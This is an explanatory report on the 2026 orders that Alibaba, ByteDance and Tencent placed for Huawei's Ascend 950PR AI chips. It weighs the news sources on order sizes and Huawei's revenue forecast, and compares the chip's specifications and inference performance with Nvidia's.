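# Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent orders for Huawei Ascend chips in 2026

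## Who are the buyers and the seller, and what is an AI chip order?

In spring 2026, China's three biggest internet companies, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, placed large orders for the Ascend 950PR, a new AI chip from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Wu reported in the Financial Times on 1 May 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei based the forecast on orders already received from large Chinese technology firms, including these three, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

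Huawei struggled to sell its previous flagship AI chip, the Ascend 910C, to private internet firms in large quantities, even though the Chinese government had campaigned for domestic semiconductors, as Reuters noted in *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026). These firms' main supplier was Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market, but US export rules had been cutting them off from its better chips.

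### The buyers

All three companies run AI models in their own apps and rent computing power to other businesses through their cloud divisions. A chip that one of them buys may be used for either purpose, and the split between the two differs a good deal from firm to firm.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, leans towards using the chips itself. Its chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, said in June 2026 that the Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, more than ten times as many as a year before. 凤凰网科技 reported that figure in *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), along with a report from the Chinese outlet LatePost that the Doubao app was earning less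 than a million yuan (about $150,000) a day. ByteDance therefore has a strong reason to look for cheap ways to produce the answers it gives away.

How much of its computing power ByteDance rents out is less certain. The business outlet Caijing reported in April 2025 that the share was under 10%, according to Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. ByteDance called Caijing's report untrue.

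Alibaba began in e-commerce and now runs China's largest AI cloud. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put Alibaba Cloud's share of what it calls the full-stack AI cloud market at 42% in the first half of 2026, more than twice the share of Volcano Engine in second place. Baidu came third and Tencent fourth, according to 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, and the Qwen consumer app passed 300 million monthly users early in 2026. Unlike most of Huawei's customers, Alibaba has a substantial chip business. Its subsidiary T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, with more than 60% of them serving outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*.

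Tencent runs WeChat, which had 1.449 billion monthly accounts (including its Chinese version, Weixin) in September 2026. It earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments, and its cloud business is smaller than Alibaba's. 腾讯's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), its third-quarter filing, attributes the faster growth of cloud revenue partly to a decision to give more computing power to model services and to the rental of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). Tencent's cloud sales evidently depended on how many chips it was willing to spare from its own products.

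In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) came to 50.5 billion yuan, as 陈 reported in *阿里最新财报* (2026). Tencent paid out 65.1 billion yuan, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). Together the two companies spent about $17 billion in three months, while Huawei expected $12 billion from all its AI chip customers in a year. The companies' totals include buildings, memory and ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and they do not separate Huawei's chips from other suppliers'. ByteDance is not listed on a stock market and publishes no comparable accounts.

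### The seller

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, made its name in telecoms equipment and phones. It designs the Ascend chips but relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture the 950 series. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process packs transistors about half as densely as the one the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Many of the Ascend line's strengths and weaknesses come from Huawei's efforts to work around that handicap.

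Huawei also runs a cloud business, which competes with all three buyers. In March 2026 the carmaker Voyah published the result of a small tender for cloud services. Alibaba came first with a bid of about 11.9 million yuan, Tencent second and Huawei third, and ByteDance's Volcano Engine also bid, according to 象先志's *阿里云与火山重分汽车云* (2026).

For the three firms, ordering Ascend chips means paying a rival, Huawei, and depending on it for supplies while it has its own data centres to fill. Nvidia does not bid against them for cloud contracts, so a cloud company would have some reason to prefer Nvidia even if the two suppliers' chips were equally good.

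### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Its two main parts are a logic die, which does the calculating, and the memory beside it, which holds the data. The best accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies connected to the logic die by thousands of tiny wires. HBM is fast, hard to make and scarce in China.

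Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer queries. Training a leading model requires tens of thousands of chips working in step, so a slow or faulty component anywhere delays the whole job. Inference is easier to split into separate tasks. Chinese model companies have therefore tended to train models on foreign chips and run them on domestic ones, as 王 described in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026), an article on Alibaba's results. This may be changing, as Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips by November 2026.

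Inference has two stages, and the difference between them explains much of the 950PR's design. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. For every token it has to read the model's weights again, along with a stored record of the conversation so far, so memory speed is usually the limit.

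As a rough example, suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip must read all of them for each token. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, so the chip can generate at most 16 tokens a second in any one conversation. The 950DT, a sister chip with the same logic dies, has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which raises the limit to 40. Operators can serve many conversations each time the chip reads the weights, so its total output is far higher, but each user still notices the difference in speed.

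Chips also differ in the number formats they handle. FP8 and FP4 store each number in eight and four bits, instead of the more traditional sixteen, which makes calculations faster but less precise. The Ascend 950 performs about one quadrillion operations a second in FP8 and two quadrillion in FP4. A quoted speed is therefore hard to interpret without its format, and comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP8 speed overstates the first chip's relative performance by a factor of about two.

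Programs use the hardware through a layer of software. Nvidia's is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN, which dates from 2018. Epoch AI judges CANN to be years behind CUDA. Most AI code assumes CUDA, so a firm that moves work to Ascend chips spends engineers' time as well as money.

A supernode is a group of accelerators linked fast enough to work as one large machine. Nvidia's standard version joins 72 chips in a rack. Huawei already sells one with 384 chips across 16 racks and planned another with up to 8,192 chips for the end of 2026. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive, although traffic between distant chips in such a large system can become congested.

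### The chips in order of strength

Six chips come up repeatedly in connection with the orders. The table ranks them by raw computing power, from strongest to weakest, using Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, as the benchmark. Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare them on paper.

| Chip | Maker | What it is | Arithmetic on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Nvidia | A newer chip, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese buyers | Nearly seven times an Ascend 950, in FP4 |
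| H200 | Nvidia | An H100 with larger and faster memory, which the US licenses case by case | Same as an H100 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 | About 0.8 of an H100 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | The 950 with faster memory, planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 | About half an H100 |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | The 950 with slower memory, and the main object of the 2026 orders | About half an H100 |
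| H20 | Nvidia | A weakened chip that Nvidia made for China | Far below an H100 |

The 910C ranks above its successors in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates imply this ranking, even though it calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip. It converts 1.5 million Ascend chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents. With each 950 counted as half an H100, each 910C must count as about 0.8 to reach that total. The 910C has much larger logic dies. The 950's advantage is in low-precision formats, but the H100-equivalent measure gives operations on shorter numbers less weight. The 950 can still be the better purchase for a buyer who wants to run models in FP8 or FP4.

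Ranking by memory speed would change the order again, putting the H20 well above the 950PR, which has only half the memory speed of the 910C. So the 950PR beats the H20 at prefill but has a serious weakness at decode, and whether that is an improvement depends on what a firm plans to use the chip for.

### What an order is, and where the three firms started

News reports use the word "order" loosely. It can mean that a firm plans to buy chips, has asked about price and delivery, has signed a contract or has taken delivery, and only delivery puts a working chip in a data centre. In March 2026, Reuters' sources said that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR, and by May the Financial Times was reporting orders that Huawei already had, but neither report is a count of chips delivered.

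A 950PR cost 50,000 to 70,000 yuan in March, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), or roughly $7,000 to $10,000. At that price, a billion dollars buys about 100,000 to 140,000 chips. But customers often buy complete servers or supernodes, whose price also covers networking, cooling and other components, so the same money buys fewer chips.

The last large round of orders before 2026 went to Nvidia, and it shows that orders can differ greatly from deliveries. Nvidia launched the H20 after the US tightened its export limits in October 2023, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. Analysts estimated 2024 shipments at about a million chips, worth some $12 billion. Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance sharply increased their H20 orders in early 2025, after cheap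 models from the Chinese startup DeepSeek set off a rush for computing power.

The Information then reported that Chinese companies, including the three, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Nvidia's sales in China for the whole previous financial year were $17 billion. The $16 billion includes orders from other Chinese companies, and The Information did not break it down by company. Even so, the orders from that one quarter were a third larger than Huawei's forecast for all of 2026.

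The buyers were hurrying because they expected Washington to stop the sales. In April 2025 it did: Nvidia announced that it now needed a US licence to export the H20, and the orders it had not yet filled were stranded. Caijing's sources described what scarcity did to the market in the meantime. ByteDance had built up a stock of chips worth about 100 billion yuan, they said, and its rivals were buying from it, with Tencent taking about 2 billion yuan's worth in the first quarter. (This is the same report that ByteDance denied.)

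That episode shows that the size of an order is weak evidence of why a company placed it. Some of the $16 billion reflected a preference for Nvidia's chips, and some reflected fear that they would soon be unavailable. The three companies' 2026 orders for Huawei chips are just as ambiguous. A company might have fully switched, meaning that it would now choose Huawei even if comparable Nvidia chips were freely on sale. It might be hedging, which means deliberately keeping several suppliers so that losing one does not stop the business. Or it might still want Nvidia chips but be unable to get them, which is forced substitution. A company could also have one of these reasons for buying inference chips and another for buying training chips.

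## What did the three firms order, and how well is it known?

It is fairly well established that by early April 2026 all three firms had ordered the Ascend 950PR, and that the orders totaled hundreds of thousands of chips. The exact total is unclear. The only published figure for a single firm is ByteDance's budget, which dates from before the chip went into production. Huawei and the three buyers did not respond when Reuters asked about the orders.

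### From plans to orders

The earliest figure is also the largest for a single firm. In December 2025 TechNode relayed a report from the Chinese site Icsmart that ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. Icsmart cited unnamed sources, and TechNode did not say how many. The sources also said Huawei would soon start delivering a first batch, under an initial order worth tens of billions of yuan.

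The reported delivery is hard to reconcile with what came later. Huawei sent out the first samples of the 950PR in January 2026 and began mass production in March at the earliest, so a large batch arriving around the turn of the year would have consisted of older chips, presumably the 910C. But in late March Reuters still reported that big private firms had been reluctant to buy the 910C in large quantities. Perhaps the delivery was delayed and ByteDance took the newer chip instead, or perhaps Icsmart had the timing wrong. The 40 billion yuan was planned spending on Ascend chips in general, not an order for the 950PR.

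ByteDance was also planning to spend far more on Nvidia chips. *ByteDance to spend about $14 billion in Nvidia chips in 2026* (Rajan, 2025) put that budget at about 100 billion yuan, on condition that Nvidia could sell its H200 in China. The article is a Reuters summary of a South China Morning Post story, which Reuters could not immediately verify. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), citing two people, put ByteDance's preliminary plan for AI capital spending in 2026 at 160 billion yuan. The Huawei and Nvidia budgets add up to 140 billion yuan, which would have left only 20 billion for buildings, memory and everything else. That seems too little, so ByteDance probably did not expect to spend both budgets in full.

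Feng's sources said that by May the company had raised its planned capital spending to more than 200 billion yuan and set aside a larger share of it for domestic chips. They gave no figure for Huawei.

The first report about the 950PR itself came from Reuters on 27 March. Two people told Reuters that customer tests had gone well and that big technology firms including ByteDance and Alibaba "plan to place orders". A third person confirmed that the firms meant to use the chip more widely than its predecessor. Reuters did not mention Tencent or say how many chips ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order. It reported that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of the chips in 2026, with mass production starting in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year.

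Some outlets immediately reported this plan as an order. One reprint of the Reuters story has "ByteDance, Alibaba Orders" in its headline. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, used the phrase "is said to have received orders" in its photo caption, although the text underneath described plans.

A week later, on 3 April, Qianer Liu reported in The Information that Chinese technology giants, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, "have placed bulk orders" totalling hundreds of thousands of chips. Liu cited five people with direct knowledge of the purchase, who said the firms wanted the chips for DeepSeek's forthcoming V4 model and that the price of the 950PR had risen 20% in the preceding weeks.

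This report is the best evidence that the orders exist, because it has the most sources and is the only one of these reports to state outright that Tencent had bought anything. It is much weaker evidence of how big the orders were. The word "including" means the total may include other buyers, and "hundreds of thousands" could mean 200,000 or 900,000. At the prices Reuters had reported the week before, that many chips would cost between 10 billion and 63 billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion to $8.7 billion.

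On 29 April, Reuters reported in *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were "reaching out to Huawei about new chip orders", citing three people familiar with the procurement discussions. That wording describes an enquiry, but if Liu's sources were right, the three firms had already placed orders and were now asking for more. Reuters did not mention any earlier orders. It cited only its own March story about firms planning to buy, so someone who read only Reuters could have thought at the end of April that nobody had signed anything.

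Two of the three people said cloud companies and GPU rental firms were also trying to place orders, but did not name any. Reuters expected output to fall short of demand, which gives every buyer a reason to ask for more than it needs.

### The $12 billion forecast

The $12 billion figure appeared on 1 May in Zijing Wu's Financial Times article *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. Wu's sources, two people with knowledge of the matter, said that most of the year's orders were for the 950PR.

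Wu did not name any of the buyers. Tom's Hardware later added the names of the three firms, and given what Liu had reported four weeks earlier, they were very likely among the buyers. But Wu's article gives no basis for saying how much of the $12 billion came from them, and it would be wrong to call the whole sum their orders, because other Chinese companies buy Ascend chips too.

The $12 billion is a revenue forecast, and the orders behind it could be worth more. Wu's sources said the forecast might rise if Huawei increased production faster than it expected. That implies Huawei either had more orders than it thought it could fill in 2026 or was confident of selling any extra chips it made. So the figure probably reflects how many chips Huawei expected to produce more than how many its customers wanted.

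Wu cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that the domestic market for Chinese suppliers' AI chips would be about $21 billion in 2026. Huawei's forecast would be 57% of that.

Nobody outside Huawei has been able to check the forecast. Reuters repeated the numbers the same day but could not immediately verify them (Arámburo, 2026, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year*). All the sources in these stories are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one reporter. Anyone who knows Huawei's internal revenue forecast is probably close to the company, which benefits from reports of strong demand for its chips. The $12 billion and 750,000-unit figures therefore call for some caution. There is less reason to doubt that the firms placed orders, because several sets of sources described the orders to three news organisations.

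Wu wrote that the 950PR entered mass production in March, while Reuters and The Information both gave April. March is perhaps the better date, because Wu's sources were looking back and the other two reports were describing a schedule. The difference matters little for the orders, since Huawei did not plan to ship in volume until the second half of the year.

### Do the numbers fit together?

The March Reuters story gives both the number of chips and the price per chip, which allows a rough check of the $12 billion figure. A card with ordinary DDR memory cost 50,000 yuan ($6,900), and a premium version with faster HBM cost 70,000 yuan. The table multiplies each price by Huawei's target of 750,000 cards, both with and without the 20% increase that Liu reported. It uses the exchange rate implied by Reuters' conversion, about 7.25 yuan to the dollar.

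| Price per card | Value of 750,000 cards | In dollars | Share of $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 yuan | 37.5 billion yuan | $5.2 billion | 43% |
| 70,000 yuan | 52.5 billion yuan | $7.2 billion | 60% |
| 60,000 yuan (lower price plus 20%) | 45 billion yuan | $6.2 billion | 52% |
| 84,000 yuan (higher price plus 20%) | 63 billion yuan | $8.7 billion | 72% |

At the March prices, the 950PR accounts for roughly half of the forecast. Even if every card were the premium version and sold at the increased price, the total would fall more than $3 billion short. Converting at about 6.75 yuan to the dollar, as news reports did by the summer, would add only around 7% to each dollar figure.

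The lower prices may be more realistic. Epoch AI lists only two versions of the Ascend 950, and the 950DT has the faster memory, so Reuters' "premium version" could be the 950DT. In that case, an ordinary 950PR would cost 50,000 yuan and the first row of the table would be correct. However, a later report puts the price of the 950DT well above 70,000 yuan, which is evidence against this reading.

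That report is AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), from a newsletter that summarises Asian technology news. It cited the Taiwanese site TechNews and described an order by DeepSeek for 160,000 950DT chips, with an estimated value of $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. The story dates from September, so the order was probably not part of the forecast Wu described in May. But at that price, Huawei would not need to sell very many of the more expensive chip to make up a few billion dollars.

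**Other Ascend models** are the simplest explanation for the gap. Wu's sources said that the majority of orders were for the 950PR, which leaves up to half for everything else. Suppose the 950PR brings in just over half of the $12 billion. Then 750,000 cards would have to sell for a little over $8,000 each on average, or about 58,000 yuan, which is within the range Reuters gave. The remainder, a little under $6 billion, would have to come from the 950DT and from older chips. That is a lot, but it's not absurd: Huawei's $7.5 billion of revenue in 2025 came entirely from older chips, because the 950 was not yet in production. (This assumes that "majority" refers to the value of the orders. Wu did not specify, and it could refer to the number of chips.)

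**Whole systems** would also help explain the gap. Wu wrote of revenue from "AI chips" and did not say whether this includes the equipment around them. If it does, each chip could bring in considerably more than the price of a card. To reach $12 billion from 750,000 950PRs alone, Huawei would need $16,000 per chip, more than twice the price of the basic card. Systems seem unlikely to account for all of that difference, but they could easily account for some of it.

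Alternatively, some of the $12 billion may belong to 2027. Wu's wording suggests otherwise, since it describes the figure as revenue that Huawei expected in 2026. But a source could have confused the value of the order book with the year's expected revenue, and because output fell short of demand, Huawei would certainly have had orders it could not fill by December.

Huawei may also have raised its production target after March, although Reuters was still using 750,000 two days before Wu's article came out. Any cards that Huawei keeps for its own cloud business would widen the gap, because they would count towards shipments without bringing in revenue from a customer.

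The two figures appear compatible. A mix of older chips, some 950DTs late in the year, complete systems and higher prices could plausibly explain the difference, but no source gives the proportions.

ByteDance's 40 billion yuan is harder to reconcile with Huawei's planned shipments. At 50,000 to 70,000 yuan per card, it would buy about 570,000 to 800,000 cards. The high estimate exceeds the number of 950PRs Huawei planned to ship in the whole year, and even the low estimate is three quarters of that number, which would leave at most 180,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and everyone else. If ByteDance had ordered on this scale, there would have been little point in the other two placing bulk orders, or in the rental companies joining the queue.

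The plan is more plausible if the 40 billion yuan was also meant to cover servers, networking and other Ascend models. Or ByteDance may have planned to buy more than Huawei would supply to one customer. The budget, drawn up in 2025, shows what ByteDance was prepared to spend, but Huawei still had to decide how to divide its chips among customers.

### How much did each firm order?

There is no published figure for Alibaba's or Tencent's orders, in chips or in money. Liu gave one total for all the buyers, and Wu gave one for Huawei's entire AI chip business, so dividing either figure by three would be guesswork.

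The evidence that each firm bought something also varies in strength. ByteDance appears in every story that names buyers, starting with the one in December. Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) also implies that ByteDance was a substantial Huawei customer by June, though it does not mention the 950PR. It cites two people who said that Iluvatar CoreX, a chip designer, could become ByteDance's third major domestic GPU supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip company.

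Alibaba first appears in the March coverage, as a firm planning to order, and then in both April stories. Tencent appears only in April, and the claim that it had placed an order, rather than made enquiries, depends on Liu's five sources.

Tencent came closest to discussing its orders publicly. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said in May that Chinese AI chips would become available in large quantities in the second half of the year, according to the same Reuters story. This matches Huawei's schedule for the 950PR. But he was talking about Chinese chips in general, and Tencent also buys from other domestic suppliers. One of Reuters' sources said Tencent was already a customer for Baidu's Kunlunxin chips.

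### Deliveries and revenue

Few chips ordered in early April could have been in use before the summer. When DeepSeek released V4 later that month, it said the price of using the larger version could fall significantly in the second half of the year, once Ascend 950 supernodes "ship at scale", which implies that they were not yet doing so.

David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that the company had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Wang did not name the customers, break down the shipments or say how many chips a supernode contained.

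The average is about three supernodes per customer, far smaller than the orders Liu described. If the three firms received 200,000 chips in Huawei's 384-chip supernodes, they would have about 520 supernodes, roughly half of all those shipped. That is possible if most of the other 370 customers bought only one or two. But the firms could also have put their cards into ordinary servers, which Wang's figure leaves out, so it neither confirms nor rules out large deliveries to them.

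The Huawei orders may not have been delivered in full. Nvidia's Chinese customers faced a far worse shortage by October, when the three firms had ordered more than three million of its RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards. One source said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

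Revenue comes last, since a supplier generally records a sale when it delivers the goods. Huawei's accounts could in principle show whether the $12 billion was realistic, but its headline results do not list AI chips separately. The Standard's *Huawei posts 22 percent growth in annual revenue* gives Huawei's 2025 revenue as 375 billion yuan from information and communications infrastructure, its largest segment, and 344.5 billion from consumer devices. Wu's figure of $7.5 billion for AI chips that year is about 54 billion yuan, or about a seventh of the infrastructure segment if Huawei counts the chips there.

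Huawei's total revenue for the first half of 2026 was 467.8 billion yuan ($69.6 billion), according to Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). If the second half were similar, the forecast $12 billion of AI chip sales would be less than a tenth of the year's total. A shortfall of several billion dollars in chip sales would be hard to distinguish from a weak year for phones by looking at total revenue.

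## What can the Ascend 950PR do, and how does it compare with Nvidia's chips?

The 950PR processes prompts quickly but generates answers slowly. On paper, it does about three times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H20, but the H20's memory is two and a half times as fast. The H200 beats the 950PR on both counts, and the B300 beats it by a wide margin. The best measured results for Huawei's new generation come from the 950DT, a sister chip with faster memory, so they are a poor guide to how well the 950PR generates answers.

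### Specifications

Speeds in the table are in petaflops, or quadrillions of operations a second. A range for a Huawei chip's speed or memory means Huawei has announced versions with different figures.

| Chip | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | None (1.5 in INT8) | None | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | $21,000, as part of a supernode |
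| Ascend 950PR | 0.8–1 | 1.56–2 | 112–128 GB | 1.4–1.6 TB/s | $7,000–10,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.8–1 | 1.56–2 | 96–144 GB | 4 TB/s | $16,000–20,000 |
| H20 | 0.3 | None | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | $12,000 |
| H200 | 2 | None | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | No list price |
| B300 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | $40,000 |

The 910C cannot calculate in FP8, but it can use INT8, which stores whole numbers in eight bits. Its price here is the $8.2 million cost of a 384-chip supernode divided by 384, so it includes networking and other rack equipment. Nvidia publishes no list prices. The H20 figure comes from analysts' estimates of 2024 sales and the B300 figure from Epoch AI, which also assumes $20,000 for the 950DT. DeepSeek's reported order implies the lower 950DT price.

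At these prices, a dollar buys about 0.2 teraflops of FP4 arithmetic and 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth on a 950PR. Epoch AI puts the B300 at 0.34 teraflops and 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. The 950PR is therefore much closer to Nvidia's best on value than on speed, although matching the B300's speed takes more chips, which need more servers, networking and power. Per dollar, the 950PR offers about four times as much FP8 arithmetic as the H20 but only about 60% as much bandwidth.

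### Why figures for the 950PR conflict

Reports list the 950PR's FP4 speed as either 2 or 1.56 petaflops, and its memory as either 128 or 112 GB. The higher speed comes from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at Huawei's annual conference in September 2025, in which Xu (2025) announced 1 petaflop in FP8 and 2 in FP4 for the whole 950 series. The lower figures are for the Atlas 350, the plug-in card that Huawei put on sale on 20 March 2026.

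Huawei's white paper on the chip's architecture lists two versions of the 950PR. The better one has 32 matrix-multiplication cores, 128 GB of memory and 1.78 petaflops in FP4. The other, used in the Atlas 350, has 28 cores, 112 GB of slower memory (1.4 TB/s) and 1.56 petaflops. Only the top version of the 950DT, which has 36 cores, reaches 2 petaflops.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a 950PR they tested for the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had yet another combination, 28 cores and 128 GB of memory. They explain that only a fraction of Huawei's logic dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and sells several grades. Nvidia, they write, sorts only the logic dies. They suspect that some variants exist only for testing.

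The 950DT has the same problem. Huawei's eight-chip server works out at 1.56 petaflops in FP4 per chip, and its 64-chip cabinet at 1.78. Both have 96 GB of memory per chip, well short of the 144 GB that Xu announced. None of the reports about the three firms' orders specifies a grade. The two listed grades of 950PR differ by about 14% in both arithmetic speed and bandwidth.

Sources also disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR has. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory. It cites the low bandwidth and a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. Reuters describes the cheaper card as using ordinary DDR memory, which fits Epoch AI's view better than Huawei's. The type of memory matters a good deal for how many chips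 Huawei can make, but users are affected by the bandwidth, on which the sources roughly agree.

Xu also said that the new chips would all have more memory than their predecessors and twice the bandwidth. But the 950PR has at most as much memory as the 910C and half the bandwidth.

### Reading prompts and writing answers

A worked example shows what the low bandwidth does. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models have 671 billion parameters (the weights), but they use only 37 billion of them for any one token, as Tan (2025) describes. Suppose each parameter takes up one byte. To write one token, the chip has to read 37 GB of weights:

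- On a 950PR, 37 GB ÷ 1.6 TB/s = 23 milliseconds per token, or about 43 tokens a second.
- On an H20, 37 GB ÷ 4 TB/s = 9 milliseconds per token, or about 108 tokens a second.

Arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip can read the prompt. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition), so with 37 billion active parameters, a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000 × 2 × 37 billion = 740 trillion operations. A 950PR running at 1 petaflop in FP8 takes 0.74 seconds to do this, and an H20, at 0.296 petaflops, takes 2.5 seconds.

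| Task | 950PR | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Write a 500-token answer | 11.6 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Total | 12.3 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

The 950PR processes the prompt more than three times as fast as the H20 but still finishes well behind it. On these assumptions, it would finish first only if the prompt were about 80 times as long as the answer. An Atlas 350 would be slightly slower than the table suggests, processing the prompt at 2.7 times the H20's speed and taking 26 milliseconds per output token.

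This very simplified example assumes that one card serves one user at its full rated speed, though no card in the comparison could hold a 671 GB model. The example also leaves out the stored record of the conversation, which Tan puts at about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek's models. Here that comes to 0.7 GB, which adds little to the 37 GB of weights.

The biggest simplification is ignoring batching. A real service writes answers to many users each time it reads the weights. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, an H20 would reach its arithmetic limit with about 37 simultaneous conversations. A 950PR would need about 310 before arithmetic, rather than memory, limited it. It could not hold that many, because at 10,000 tokens each, their records alone would fill more than 200 GB. In practice, much of the 950PR's arithmetic capacity would therefore sit unused while it writes.

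The obvious solution is to run the two jobs on different chips. A group of 950PRs processes the prompts, then sends each conversation's record over the network to chips with faster memory, which generate the answers. Sending 0.7 GB takes only about 14 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit link, the kind Huawei builds into its 950DT server. Huawei designed the 950 series for this arrangement, with the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. In principle, the three firms could also pair the 950PR with the H20s they already own, though they would have to make Huawei's and Nvidia's software work together.

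Huawei made a prefill chip partly because prompts have been getting longer as people use AI agents. But operators store the records of earlier prompts and reuse them when the same text comes back. In DeepSeek's own service in December 2026, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and 97.2% of those came from storage, so the chips had to process only around 2,800 new tokens per request. Services like that need much less prefill capacity than the length of their prompts suggests.

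Xu said the 950PR was also intended for recommendation systems, a use that has had less attention. These programs choose which videos, products or posts to show people. He gave e-commerce, content and social media as examples, which are the main businesses of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent respectively. The firms could therefore make good use of the chip without running chatbots on it.

### The claim of 2.8 times an H20

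When Huawei launched the Atlas 350, it said the card had 2.87 times the computing power of an H20. News reports often shorten this to "2.8 times" or "nearly three times". Tom's Hardware described the figure as a comparison of FP4 speed and pointed out that nobody could verify it, because Nvidia chips of the H20's generation do not support FP4.

Huawei's figure matches a comparison in the older 16-bit format, in which the Atlas 350 reaches 425 teraflops and the H20 reaches 148, a ratio of 2.87. It doesn't match an FP4 comparison, since the card's FP4 speed is more than five times the H20's FP8 speed. The figure is probably a fair comparison of 16-bit arithmetic that people who repeated it mistakenly linked to the card's FP4 speed.

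Even so, that comparison is a weak basis for choosing a chip because it covers only arithmetic. The H20's memory is 2.86 times as fast as the Atlas 350's, a lead almost exactly as large as the Atlas 350's in arithmetic. The Atlas 350 also draws up to 600 watts against the H20's 400, which reduces its advantage in 16-bit arithmetic to about 1.9 times per watt.

FP4 reduces the memory a model needs. TrendForce, a market research firm, cited a Chinese report's example of a 70-billion-parameter model that normally needs 140 GB and would fit into 35 GB. Chips without FP4 can also save this memory by storing weights in four bits and converting them to a longer format for the arithmetic. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, a software vendor's guide, describes this method on the Ascend 910B, an older chip that lacks FP4. The 950PR adds faster calculation with four-bit numbers, which is useful only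 if the model still gives good answers at such low precision.

### How supernodes make up for weaker chips

Large models need many chips anyway, and Huawei can benefit from this by linking its chips in a supernode. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 consist largely of 256 "experts", which are blocks of weights, and each token uses only a few of them. If an operator spreads the experts over hundreds of chips, each chip holds just one or two. Each chip then reads far fewer weights at each step and handles tokens from many users at once. But every token's data must travel between chips several times, so the links have to be fast.

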